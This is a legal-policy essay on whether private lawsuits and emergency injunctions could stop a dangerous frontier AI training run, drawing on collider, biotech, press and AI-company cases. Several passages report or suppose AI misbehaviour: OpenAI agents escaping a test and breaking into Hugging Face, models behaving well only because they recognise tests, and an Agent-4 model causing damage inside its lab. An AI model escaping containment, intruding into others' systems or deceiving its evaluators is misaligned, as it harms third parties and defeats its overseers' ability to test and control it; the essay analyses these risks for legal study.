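Citizen suits may also become unavailable. Phillis counts four pending federal cases that challenge them on the ground that enforcing federal law is the president's job. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, private groups would lose a way of suing a lab that the White House wanted to protect.

In Louisiana, three groups are trying to stop seven proposed gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre. On 2 December they asked a state judge to block the state utility regulator's use of a fast-track procedure, which they say it adopted illegally, according to WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026). The regulator expects to vote on the plants on 16 December. An injunction could delay Meta's expansion, but it would not affect chips that already have power.

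### Whether private lawsuits can replace legislation

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that courts are too slow to make the basic rules for AI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was not close to being resolved. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly doubled to nearly $20 billion. He thinks this growth affects the eventual ruling, because judges become reluctant to upset an industry on which so many businesses and investors depend. A plaintiff who waits for better evidence of danger may therefore face a judge who is more reluctant to restrain the lab.

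Private lawsuits have already helped change some AI products. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let product-liability claims go ahead. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Both companies made these changes before any verdict. Regulators and legislators were also pressing them, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

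Those changes affected products that people were already using, and families sued after a death. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs the decisive system internally before the public can use it, so there may be no injured user to sue. A lab might still act early if it expected to pay damages for a disaster, but that threat is weak if the disaster could bankrupt the company or leave nobody to collect them.

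Wilf-Townsend does not think the delays are inevitable, and he urges judges to use their powers to speed cases up. His example of a fast result is the preliminary injunction Anthropic won in 2026 against the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic could point to a specific government decision that had already harmed its business, and it had the money to challenge it at once.

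## Proving a catastrophe that has not happened: the Large Hadron Collider cases

Anyone who sues to prevent an AI takeover has to argue from a harm that has never happened, unlike Anthropic in its case against the Defense Department. The nearest precedents are lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the French-Swiss border near Geneva that collides beams of subatomic particles so that physicists can study what comes out. CERN, a European intergovernmental organisation, built and runs it. In 2008, opponents in the United States and Europe asked courts to stop the collider because they feared that it could destroy the Earth. They failed, and the judges who gave full reasons did not decide for themselves whether it was safe.

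### The lawsuit in Hawaii

On 21 March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN, the U.S. Department of Energy and its Fermilab laboratory, and the National Science Foundation in federal court in Hawaii. Wagner had already tried and failed to stop an American collider. The two men said the Large Hadron Collider might end the world by creating a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth, a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole) that set off a runaway reaction, or a strangelet (a hypothetical form of matter) that converted the planet into more of itself.

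The complaint named no basis for the court's jurisdiction, and the judge found only one possible basis, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. American agencies had helped pay for the collider, so the plaintiffs could argue that those agencies should have studied the danger first.

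On 26 September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*. She concluded that the American contribution was not a major federal action and that she had no power to hear the case. Her reasons concerned funding and control. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost, and judges in an earlier case had found 10 per cent too little. It had a seat on CERN's council as an observer but no vote. The plaintiffs disputed the point about control at the hearing but offered no substantial written evidence.

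Gillmor therefore never had to decide whether the collider was safe. The government had given her a report in which CERN's own safety group found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed and called the debate extremely complex. But she wrote that Congress did not pass NEPA to bring that debate into federal court, and she quoted a Supreme Court opinion that leaves policy disagreements to the political process.

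Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii, California and other western states. On 24 August 2010, three judges upheld the dismissal on the ground of standing instead of NEPA. Their decision, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), is unpublished and does not bind later courts. The judges said that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that the missing impact statement would not have caused the destruction of the Earth, because the U.S. government did not control CERN. A ruling for Wagner would also have changed nothing, since CERN ran the collider and nobody had properly served it with the complaint.

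### The European courts

CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states for its official work, so suing it in Europe was no easier. In August 2008, opponents including the German biochemist Otto Rössler took CERN and its 20 member countries to the European Court of Human Rights and asked for an order suspending the project while the case continued. The judges refused the order on 29 August, three days after the filing, according to Science 2.0. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported shortly before the planned start on 10 September that the court had yet to rule on whether the collider violated the right to life.

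A German woman living in Zurich sued the German government to make it use its position at CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. She thought the planet had less than five years left in the worst case. The administrative court in Cologne turned down her emergency request on 8 September, and a higher court had rejected her appeals by the end of the year. In February 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to take her case.

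The German judges applied a test more generous to plaintiffs than the U.S. Supreme Court's in *Winter*. They wrote that the greater the danger to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. If a scientific project might cause an apocalyptic disaster, current knowledge must rule that disaster out for practical purposes. A plaintiff who faced a five per cent chance of extinction might well win under this test.

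But a plaintiff must first explain how the disaster would happen, and the judges required this even when the feared disaster was the destruction of the Earth. The woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). She said herself that some of her ideas were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. She also wanted the government to disprove the danger by experiment. The judges objected that anyone could then block any research by inventing a warning to fit it. They contrasted her case with earlier nuclear power cases, in which everybody agreed that radioactivity was deadly but disputed whether engineers could control it.

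The judges also limited their role to checking whether the government had assessed the scientific risks responsibly, rather than settling the scientific controversy themselves.

| Date | Event | Days since the Hawaii complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2008 | Wagner and Sancho sue in Hawaii | 0 |
| 29 August 2008 | The European Court of Human Rights refuses to suspend the project | 161 |
| 8 September 2008 | The Cologne court refuses an emergency order | 171 |
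| 10 September 2008 | The collider starts | 173 |
| 26 September 2008 | Gillmor dismisses the Hawaii case | 189 |
| 18 February 2010 | Germany's Constitutional Court declines the case | 699 |
| 24 August 2010 | The Ninth Circuit upholds the dismissal | 886 |

The lawsuits did not delay the collider, which started before any of them was over. According to The Local, a mechanical fault stopped it after nine days and kept it out of action for 14 months. The German judges accepted that an ordinary final judgment would come only after the collider had reached the energy the woman feared, so they let her challenge the refusal of an emergency order without waiting for the full case.

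### Tiny probabilities and the experts who supply them

If Wagner had overcome the problems of jurisdiction and standing, Gillmor would have had to weigh a very small chance of an enormous loss. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argues that the usual analysis for a preliminary injunction starts to fail here. If the judge multiplies the harm by its probability, even a minute chance of everyone dying outweighs the harm of delaying an experiment, so anybody who can imagine a doomsday can stop a project. If the judge instead requires the harm to be likely, as *Winter* does, nobody can get an injunction against a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, a risk few people would knowingly accept for the sake of an experiment.

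Judges cannot check the physics themselves, because that takes years of training, and most people with the training work in a field whose members want the experiment to go ahead. Johnson would have judges examine the experts' incentives and reasoning instead. They can ask who employs the experts, whether the experts' careers depend on the project, whether the experts replaced one safety argument with another when the first failed, and how much of the theory anyone has tested. Judges already ask similar questions about witnesses in ordinary cases.

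In Hawaii these questions would have exposed some conflicts of interest. CERN had set up the group that produced the safety report. Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, also submitted a brief to Gillmor. The plaintiffs treated that brief as support for their case, and physicists including two Nobel laureates then told the Ninth Circuit that the plaintiffs had misread it, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed the physicists' brief on appeal.

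But an expert with a conflict of interest can still be right, and the case for the collider's safety did not depend on a single theory. The German ruling summarises three arguments. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate at once. Even if that theory is wrong, the Earth has survived the similar collisions that cosmic rays have always caused in its atmosphere. Very dense stars also exist, and they would not if microscopic black holes could destroy them. The last two arguments rely on observations that someone with no connection to CERN could check.

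Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, question the risk estimates themselves, using the collider as their test case. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

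P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in Oxford in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose that an argument for such a figure has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a million if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of disaster. That is 10³¹ times larger than the experts' figure, so their figure hardly affects the total. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to eight expected deaths.

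This example also shows why the argument is hard to use in court. The one in 1,000 and the one in a million are invented, and CERN's lawyers could say so. Even if a judge accepted them, one in a billion is far below "likely". A plaintiff can use the argument to discredit a very small estimate, but needs other evidence to establish a large one. A defendant can respond by offering several safety arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

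### An injunction against engineered bacteria

Another group of plaintiffs did stop a new technology, without proving that it was dangerous. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered bacteria that cause frost to form on plants. They wanted to apply the new strain to crops such as potatoes, where they hoped it would displace the natural strain and protect the plants from frost. The university needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it received NIH money for genetic research. This would have been the first release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment that NIH had approved. NIH's scientific advisers first supported the plan 7–5, with two abstentions, and then 19–0 after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one.

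Three environmental groups and two individuals sued in September 1983. The release was due on about 25 May 1984. About a week earlier, Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped it with a preliminary injunction in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). He also barred NIH from approving any other releases.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley test. Like the collider's opponents, the plaintiffs relied on NEPA, but here nobody seriously disputed that the law applied. The question was whether NIH had complied with it. The judges found that NIH had failed to consider what would happen if the bacteria spread, though they did not find that the bacteria would cause a disaster. The advisers' minutes dealt with the possible spread in one sentence, which an adviser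 had copied almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. According to that sentence, wind or insects might carry some bacteria away, but only a few would survive. None of the advisers had considered what the survivors might do, although NIH had listed the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in 1976.

The plaintiffs did not have to prove an ecological disaster to show irreparable harm either, because the judges treated the lack of a proper review as an irreparable injury in itself. After *Winter*, plaintiffs could no longer rely on that, though courts can still halt projects in such cases. In March 2009, four months after *Winter*, a federal judge halted construction of a $113 million computer centre in Berkeley, which the University of California was planning with a federal laboratory. A citizens' group had raised serious questions about whether the project needed a federal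 review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save Strawberry Canyon v. Energy Dep't* (2009).

The appeals judges in *Heckler* lifted Sirica's wider ban, which they thought went too far at that stage. One of them, George MacKinnon, also criticised the plaintiffs for ignoring NIH's invitation to comment on the experiment and then delaying it by going to court. He feared that such lawsuits could cripple genetic engineering, and a lab's lawyers would probably quote him against anyone who tried to halt a training run.

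An agency can usually fix a missing review by carrying one out. The Environmental Protection Agency later gave the company Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit to test altered bacteria. The same foundation sued again, and in March 1986 a judge ruled that the permit was lawful, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the Department of Energy in a dispute over a laboratory for dangerous pathogens in California. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012) explains that the department had properly examined the risk that terrorists would attack the laboratory or steal a pathogen. The judges did not require it to eliminate that risk.

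### The same arguments against a frontier lab

Plaintiffs suing a frontier lab would avoid some of Wagner's difficulties. He sued agencies that did not control the collider, but they could sue the company that runs the data centre, and its head office might be a few miles from the court. The Ninth Circuit's objections about causation and remedy would mostly disappear. The lab would still call the plaintiffs' fears speculative, but they have better answers to that objection than Wagner did.

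One answer is that the developers share the fear. CERN's safety group saw no basis for concern, whereas Amodei, who heads a frontier lab, puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 per cent. A judge who followed Johnson's advice would find this significant, because company leaders have a financial reason to play down their product's danger. The lab could reply that alarming statements also make its models sound powerful. The reasoning of Ord and colleagues applies to high estimates too. If the argument behind the 25 per cent is flawed, the real risk could be much lower.

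Real incidents help plaintiffs in an AI case meet the demand for a coherent account. Nobody had ever seen a microscopic black hole, but OpenAI's agents did escape from a test and break into Hugging Face. That incident is evidence for the first steps of a takeover. The plaintiffs would still need expert witnesses for the later steps, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.

AI labs also have no equivalent of CERN's cosmic-ray evidence. CERN could argue that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years without catastrophe, while a lab can say at most that its earlier, weaker models did no lasting damage.

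Errors in a lab's safety case may also be easier to quantify. Suppose a lab estimates from its tests that a model has a one in a million chance of escaping, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. If such a model would escape one time in ten, the overall risk is about one in 200. The plaintiffs could look for evidence for the 5 per cent figure in the lab's records, because its staff may have caught earlier models doing the same thing.

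Disagreement among experts could help or hurt plaintiffs in an AI case. Most physicists who studied the question thought the collider was safe, and even the dissenters claimed only that nobody had disproved their theories. AI researchers are much more divided about takeover. Under the German test, a danger that experts seriously discuss can oblige the state to take precautions. In the United States, the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private companies, and a judge might do as Gillmor did and leave the matter to politicians. That would not help the plaintiffs if the White House supports the lab.

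The plaintiffs would also need a law like NEPA, under which the plaintiffs in *Heckler* won, but NEPA applies only to federal agencies and to projects that depend on them. Sirica refused to block NIH from approving experiments that private companies had submitted voluntarily, because he doubted his jurisdiction. A lab that trains a model with its own money, on private land, is in a similar position to those companies.

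That could change as the government became more involved. Gillmor considered federal funding and control, and the officials on OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* would give the government much more control than it had at CERN. Even then, after *Winter*, a judge might order an impact statement but let training continue.

A law that required labs to assess the risks before each large training run would be more useful to plaintiffs. They could argue that the lab had left an obvious danger out of its assessment, without having to prove that the danger was real. If they won, the lab could write a better assessment and start again, so the plaintiffs might gain only a delay.

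Plaintiffs must sue in time to win even a delay. The plaintiffs in *Heckler* waited about eight months for their injunction, and they got it before the release because the scientists had a planting date. With OpenBrain's daily updates, a plaintiff would have no such date.

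## How quickly emergency orders are granted and suspended

A plaintiff who fears an AI system and has no known date to work towards has to ask for an order at once and persuade the judge that the request is urgent. Judges have granted some such requests on the day they received them and taken months over others. Appeals courts have suspended orders within a week.

### The timetable

Before filing, lawyers draft the complaint, the emergency motion, a proposed order for the judge to sign and sworn statements from witnesses. This might take a day or two with a willing whistleblower, but could take weeks without one.

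Lawyers file electronically, and the clerk's office usually assigns a judge within hours. If that judge is away, a duty judge can take the motion. In San Francisco's federal court, the clerk assigns some civil cases to a magistrate judge, who can't grant an injunction unless both sides consent. An urgent case there may have to move to another judge first.

The judge then reads the papers and can refuse the TRO, grant it or give the defendant a day or more to respond. A well-known company's lawyers can be reached quickly, so most judges will want to hear from them first. Orders without notice are more common when the defendant might hide something. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained one against a group of companies including GM UniverseApps of Cyprus. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary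 Restraining Order as Modified* (2026) froze the defendants' assets, and the judge kept the papers under seal. A company that knew a freeze was coming could move its money. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about a lab that might delete its logs or copy a model to another site.

Over the next few weeks, both sides prepare for the preliminary injunction hearing. They normally have to confer before discovery can begin, but a judge can order expedited discovery, with documents due in days and a few witnesses questioned under oath. If the judge has refused a temporary restraining order, the ordinary timetable applies unless the judge shortens it. The Northern District of California requires at least 35 days between a motion and its hearing, and there is no general deadline for the judge to rule after that.

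The losing side can appeal the same day, but it normally has to ask the trial judge for a stay, which suspends the order, before asking the appeals court. Either court can grant an administrative stay, a brief one that gives the judges time to read the papers. In a 2024 immigration case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an administrative stay usually reflects no view of who should win, and that it should last no longer than the judges need to decide whether to grant a stay during the appeal.

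Judges deciding whether to grant a stay pending appeal apply the *Nken v. Holder* test, which considers the applicant's likelihood of success on appeal, irreparable injury to the applicant, harm to the other parties and the public interest. The first two factors matter most. The applicant must show more than a "better than negligible" chance of success and more than a mere possibility of irreparable injury. If it does, the judges weigh the other two factors, which merge into one when the government is the opposing party. An applicant has no right to a stay, even if it would suffer irreparable injury without one.

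A party that loses in the appeals court can apply to the Supreme Court justice responsible for that region (Elena Kagan for California). The justice can decide alone or refer the application to all nine justices, and the other side typically gets about a week to respond. The applicant generally has to show a reasonable probability that four justices would agree to hear the case, a fair prospect that five would rule for it, and likely irreparable harm.

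### The Pentagon Papers

The Supreme Court can decide a case within about two weeks of its filing, as it did in the Pentagon Papers case. On Sunday 13 June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from the papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The government sued on Tuesday, after the third instalment, and Judge Murray Gurfein granted a TRO that day. He held a hearing on Friday, partly in private so that officials could explain which documents worried them, and refused a preliminary injunction on Saturday.

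The newspaper still could not publish, because an appeals judge extended the restraint within hours. The full appeals court later kept it in force and sent the case back to Gurfein. *The Washington Post* had meanwhile started its own series. Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to stop it on the evening of 18 June, and an appeals court overruled him in the early hours of 19 June. The Supreme Court took both cases on 25 June, heard argument on the 26th and ruled 6–3 for the newspapers on the 30th.

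Courts barred the *Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers for 15 days, although the trial judge ruled in its favour after four. Besides suspending orders issued by a trial court, an appeals court can temporarily restrain a defendant who won there. A plaintiff who failed to stop a training run could ask for this kind of restraint, called an injunction pending appeal.

Few plaintiffs could expect courts to move this fast. The president's lawyers were asking for the order, and every day of restraint arguably violated the newspapers' constitutional rights. The judges also had the documents, so they did not need months of discovery to learn what the newspapers planned to print. Even so, Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the Court had been "almost irresponsibly feverish".

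### The hydrogen bomb article

The harm feared in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) was much closer to that in a takeover scenario. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland, who had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from interviews and public sources. The government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren heard both sides and granted a temporary restraining order the next day. He planned the next hearing for a week later but held it on 26 March because both sides wanted more time to prepare sworn statements.

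Warren granted the preliminary injunction that day. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that no terrorist could build a bomb from it, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

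This is probably the closest an American judge has come to the reasoning that a plaintiff in an AI case would need. Warren treated the scale of annihilation as a reason to act even though he did not find it likely. *Winter* made that harder 29 years later. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons and lets the government seek an injunction to protect it, whereas no comparable law covers a dangerous training run.

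The appeal moved slowly. In July the Supreme Court refused to make the appeals court hurry, noting that the magazine's side had waited nearly three months to ask for a faster schedule. The appeals judges heard argument on 13 September. Three days later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case on 17 September, and the magazine published.

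The injunction delayed the article by about six months, but it didn't bind Hansen or the newspaper. An order against one frontier lab would have the same weakness if a rival were close behind.

### Waymo and the engineer's files

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber in San Francisco on 23 February 2017. It said Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. The files concerned lidar, which uses lasers to map a car's surroundings. Waymo asked for a preliminary injunction on 10 March, and Judge William Alsup allowed expedited discovery, including inspections of Uber's equipment.

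Alsup ruled on 11 May, 62 days after Waymo's request. He found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files and that Uber knew or should have known. He ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar work and to return the files by the end of the month. But Waymo had much weaker evidence that Uber had used its secrets, and Alsup let Uber's self-driving programme continue.

Uber dismissed Levandowski on 30 May, after he refused to cooperate with its efforts to comply with the court's order. A judge can therefore remove an important person from a project in about two months. That might matter at a lab where one executive controlled access to the models, but less so if the models were doing most of the research.

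New evidence continued to emerge after the injunction. In November 2017, Alsup postponed the trial after learning of a letter in which a former Uber security employee accused the company of stealing trade secrets and hiding its communications. The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day, with Waymo receiving Uber shares worth about $245 million.

### The order against OpenAI

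A court has issued a TRO against OpenAI. On 21 May 2025, OpenAI released a video announcing its purchase of Io Products, a hardware start-up led by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. A smaller company called iyO, which was developing a wearable "audio computer", sued for trademark infringement over the name. It requested a TRO on 9 June, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc. (3:25-cv-04861)*. Judge Trina Thompson granted the order on 20 June. OpenAI soon took down the video and the announcement, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI embarrassingly pulls Jony Ive video, io announcement due to trademark suit* (2025) reported.

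Judge Thompson took much longer to decide whether OpenAI was obeying the order. On 11 July iyO asked her to hold OpenAI in contempt for putting an announcement of the deal back on its website, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Ive Accused of 'Brazenly' Violating 'io' Trademark Ban* (2025). She ruled on 10 September, 61 days later, that OpenAI had not violated the order. With a similar delay in a case about a training run, the lab could finish the disputed work before the judge decided whether it was allowed.

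Thompson had set the TRO to last until she ruled on a preliminary injunction, with a hearing planned for 7 October. She granted the injunction on 23 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026). The TRO had by then lasted 307 days. Because both sides had argued before Thompson and the TRO ran well beyond 14 days, the appeals judges treated the TRO as a preliminary injunction, so OpenAI could appeal it.

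The Ninth Circuit rejected that appeal in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025), 12 days after the argument. OpenAI had objected that it would not release a product for at least a year. The judges said the video might be an infringing advertisement. They also said the future infringement was imminent enough, since a working prototype existed and the company planned to sell it under the disputed name. A plaintiff worried about an AI system could use similar evidence, such as a finished model and a dated plan to deploy it.

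But the trademark owner had an advantage in proving irreparable harm. Federal law presumes such harm once a trademark owner shows that it will probably win, and the defendant must then disprove it. Legislators could write the same presumption into a law on frontier AI, which would help plaintiffs meet the hardest part of the *Winter* test.

### The order against Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned an AI system's actions, and the court's order never took effect. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for customers. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and tried to block it. When that failed, Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar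 California law.

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction the same day, and Judge Maxine Chesney granted it 125 days later, on 9 March 2026. In January Amazon had opposed delaying the hearing, arguing that the harm was continuing, according to Mealey's *Amazon* (2026). The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Chesney treated continuing unauthorised access as irreparable harm and gave little weight to business that Perplexity would lose by stopping illegal conduct.

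Perplexity wanted Amazon to post a bond of at least $1 billion. Judge Chesney required no bond, because Perplexity had based the figure on its market valuation and the evidence did not show how much this one restriction would cost the company. Her decision is encouraging for plaintiffs with little money, although a lab could probably document its losses more precisely, using the daily cost of idle chips.

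Chesney refused a stay during the appeal but suspended her order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for one. On 16 March, the day before the order would have taken effect, two appeals judges granted an administrative stay. This suspended the order until the court could rule on a longer stay (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Stays then protected Perplexity until the appeal was over (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

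On 4 August three appeals judges threw out the injunction. Comet sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, while the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges concluded that the user was the one entering Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only a tool, "however advanced it is". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September.

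The decision could affect lawsuits over AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but it does not clearly protect the labs. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the judges did not decide what would happen if an AI agent contacted the other company's servers directly. When a lab runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, no customer is involved, so a plaintiff could argue that the lab is the user.

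On 1 December, 392 days after Amazon sued Perplexity, the trial judge dismissed parts of a revised complaint but let Amazon pursue claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). By then, no injunction had ever restrained Perplexity.

### Comparing the speeds

Days in this table run from the complaint. Dashes mark appeals left out of the comparison.

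| Case | Complaint | First main order | Days | Action on appeal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 9 April 1952 | Injunction, 30 April | 21 | Suspended the same day | 21 |
| Pentagon Papers (*New York Times*) | 15 June 1971 | TRO, 15 June | 0 | Supreme Court ends the restraint, 30 June | 15 |
| *Progressive* | 8 March 1979 | TRO, 9 March | 1 | Argument, 13 September | 189 |
| *Waymo v. Uber* | 23 February 2017 | Partial injunction, 11 May | 77 | – | – |
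| *Musk v. OpenAI* | 5 August 2024 | Injunction refused, 4 March 2025 | 211 | – | – |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | 17 September 2024 | Injunction, 2 October | 15 | – | – |
| *iyO v. IO Products* | 9 June 2025 | TRO, 20 June | 11 | Upheld, 3 December | 177 |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | 4 November 2025 | Injunction, 9 March 2026 | 125 | Suspended, 16 March; overturned, 4 August | 132; 273 |
| Anthropic's suit against the Defense Department | 9 March 2026 | Injunction, 26 March | 17 | – | – |

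Musk's figure is misleading on its own, because he did not request the injunction until 29 November 2024. The judge refused it 95 days later.

The orders that came within three weeks mostly concerned something the judge could examine on paper, such as a magazine article, a brand name or an act of government. Waymo and Amazon needed a judge to understand how a competitor's technology worked, and waited two to four months after requesting orders. A case about a frontier model would probably resemble theirs, unless the plaintiff found a simpler issue to sue over.

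These cases are not a representative sample. They are famous partly because they moved quickly or involved a president or a large company, while a judge can refuse an unknown plaintiff's request for a TRO in one paragraph without any newspaper reporting it. Any list of completed orders would also omit requests still awaiting a ruling, such as the NAACP's over xAI's turbines, which had gone 177 days without one by the end of October.

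The federal judiciary's routine statistics track whole cases, so they don't show how often judges grant temporary restraining orders or how long a preliminary injunction typically takes. A 1990 law requires the courts to publish a list twice a year of civil motions that judges have left undecided for more than six months. In *AI 2027*, the crisis ends about three months after the leak, so a judge could leave a motion undecided throughout the crisis without appearing on that list.

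### What lengthens the wait

Technical evidence takes time even when both sides cooperate. The outcome of Amazon's case depended on which computer contacted which server, a simpler question than whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. The plaintiff's experts might need access to the model, several weeks of tests and a way to show that the model was not behaving differently because it recognised them. The lab's experts would then want time to respond.

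Secrecy adds further delays. In *Progressive*, the government put some of its evidence in sworn statements that only people with security clearance could read. Alsup issued his Waymo ruling under seal, and the public version appeared four days later. A frontier lab would ask for similar protection for its training methods, and some of its test results might help people make biological weapons. The lawyers could spend the first week arguing over who could see the evidence.

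If the two sides disagree about what happened, the judge may also want to hear witnesses in person. The employee who wrote an alarming memo might contradict the head of research, and the judge would have trouble deciding whom to believe from written statements alone. Levandowski refused to answer questions in Waymo's case because he feared prosecution. Lab employees might do the same after an incident that could lead to criminal charges.

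Judges are also reluctant to halt a business before trial. In its Perplexity opinion, the Ninth Circuit warned that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). This reluctance makes judges more likely to ask for another round of filings when they are unsure, and the defendant can keep working in the meantime.

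A defendant can also slow a case by making a temporary promise. If a lab agreed not to release its new model until the hearing, the judge might think the emergency was over and set a relaxed schedule. The promise would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not stop a model like Agent-4, which does its damage inside the company. The plaintiff would have to explain why internal use was the real emergency. iyO also faced little urgency once it had its TRO, and the preliminary injunction came 198 days after the date first set for the hearing.

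### Why appeals courts suspend fast orders

A defendant needs to show very little to get an administrative stay. Judges usually aim to keep things as they are, but in a case about a training run the two sides would disagree about what that means. The lab would say that its cluster was already running when the plaintiff sued. The plaintiff would say that the more powerful model did not exist yet, and that a stay would let the lab create it before the court heard the appeal.

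The temporary stays in Perplexity's appeal lasted 141 days, from the first stay to the final decision, and the company's assistant could shop on Amazon throughout. That was an inconvenience for the retailer, but a lab that can train a new model in three weeks, as OpenBrain can, could train six in that time.

Appeals judges decide questions of law for themselves, but they normally accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. In Amazon's case, which Chesney had called a close question, the appeals judges disagreed with her about the meaning of "access", a point of law. In iyO's case, they reviewed Thompson's findings about confusion and harm under the more forgiving standard and upheld them. A novel legal claim against a frontier lab would be vulnerable on appeal, as Amazon's was, even if the trial judge believed all the plaintiff's evidence.

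A judge who rules in a few days has less time to make findings that an appeals court would respect. The order may also be too broad, because nobody has yet explained which parts of the defendant's work cause the danger. The Ninth Circuit noted that Thompson's order covered only products similar to iyO's and left OpenAI free to use the name for anything else. Chesney had also limited her order, to password-protected parts of Amazon's site, so a narrow scope alone is not enough to keep an order in force.

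A plaintiff would have the best chance of keeping an emergency order in force with an established legal claim and a request the lab could easily meet, such as preserving a model's logs. The lab would struggle to show that storing files for a few weeks caused it irreparable injury, which *Nken* requires for a stay.

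## Musk v. OpenAI from complaint to verdict

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had neither of these advantages. He wanted a judge to block a major corporate restructuring, relying on a promise that was not in any contract. He had vast wealth and inside knowledge of the company's early years, and the judge took his main claim seriously. Even so, the dispute took more than two years to reach a verdict and never produced an injunction.

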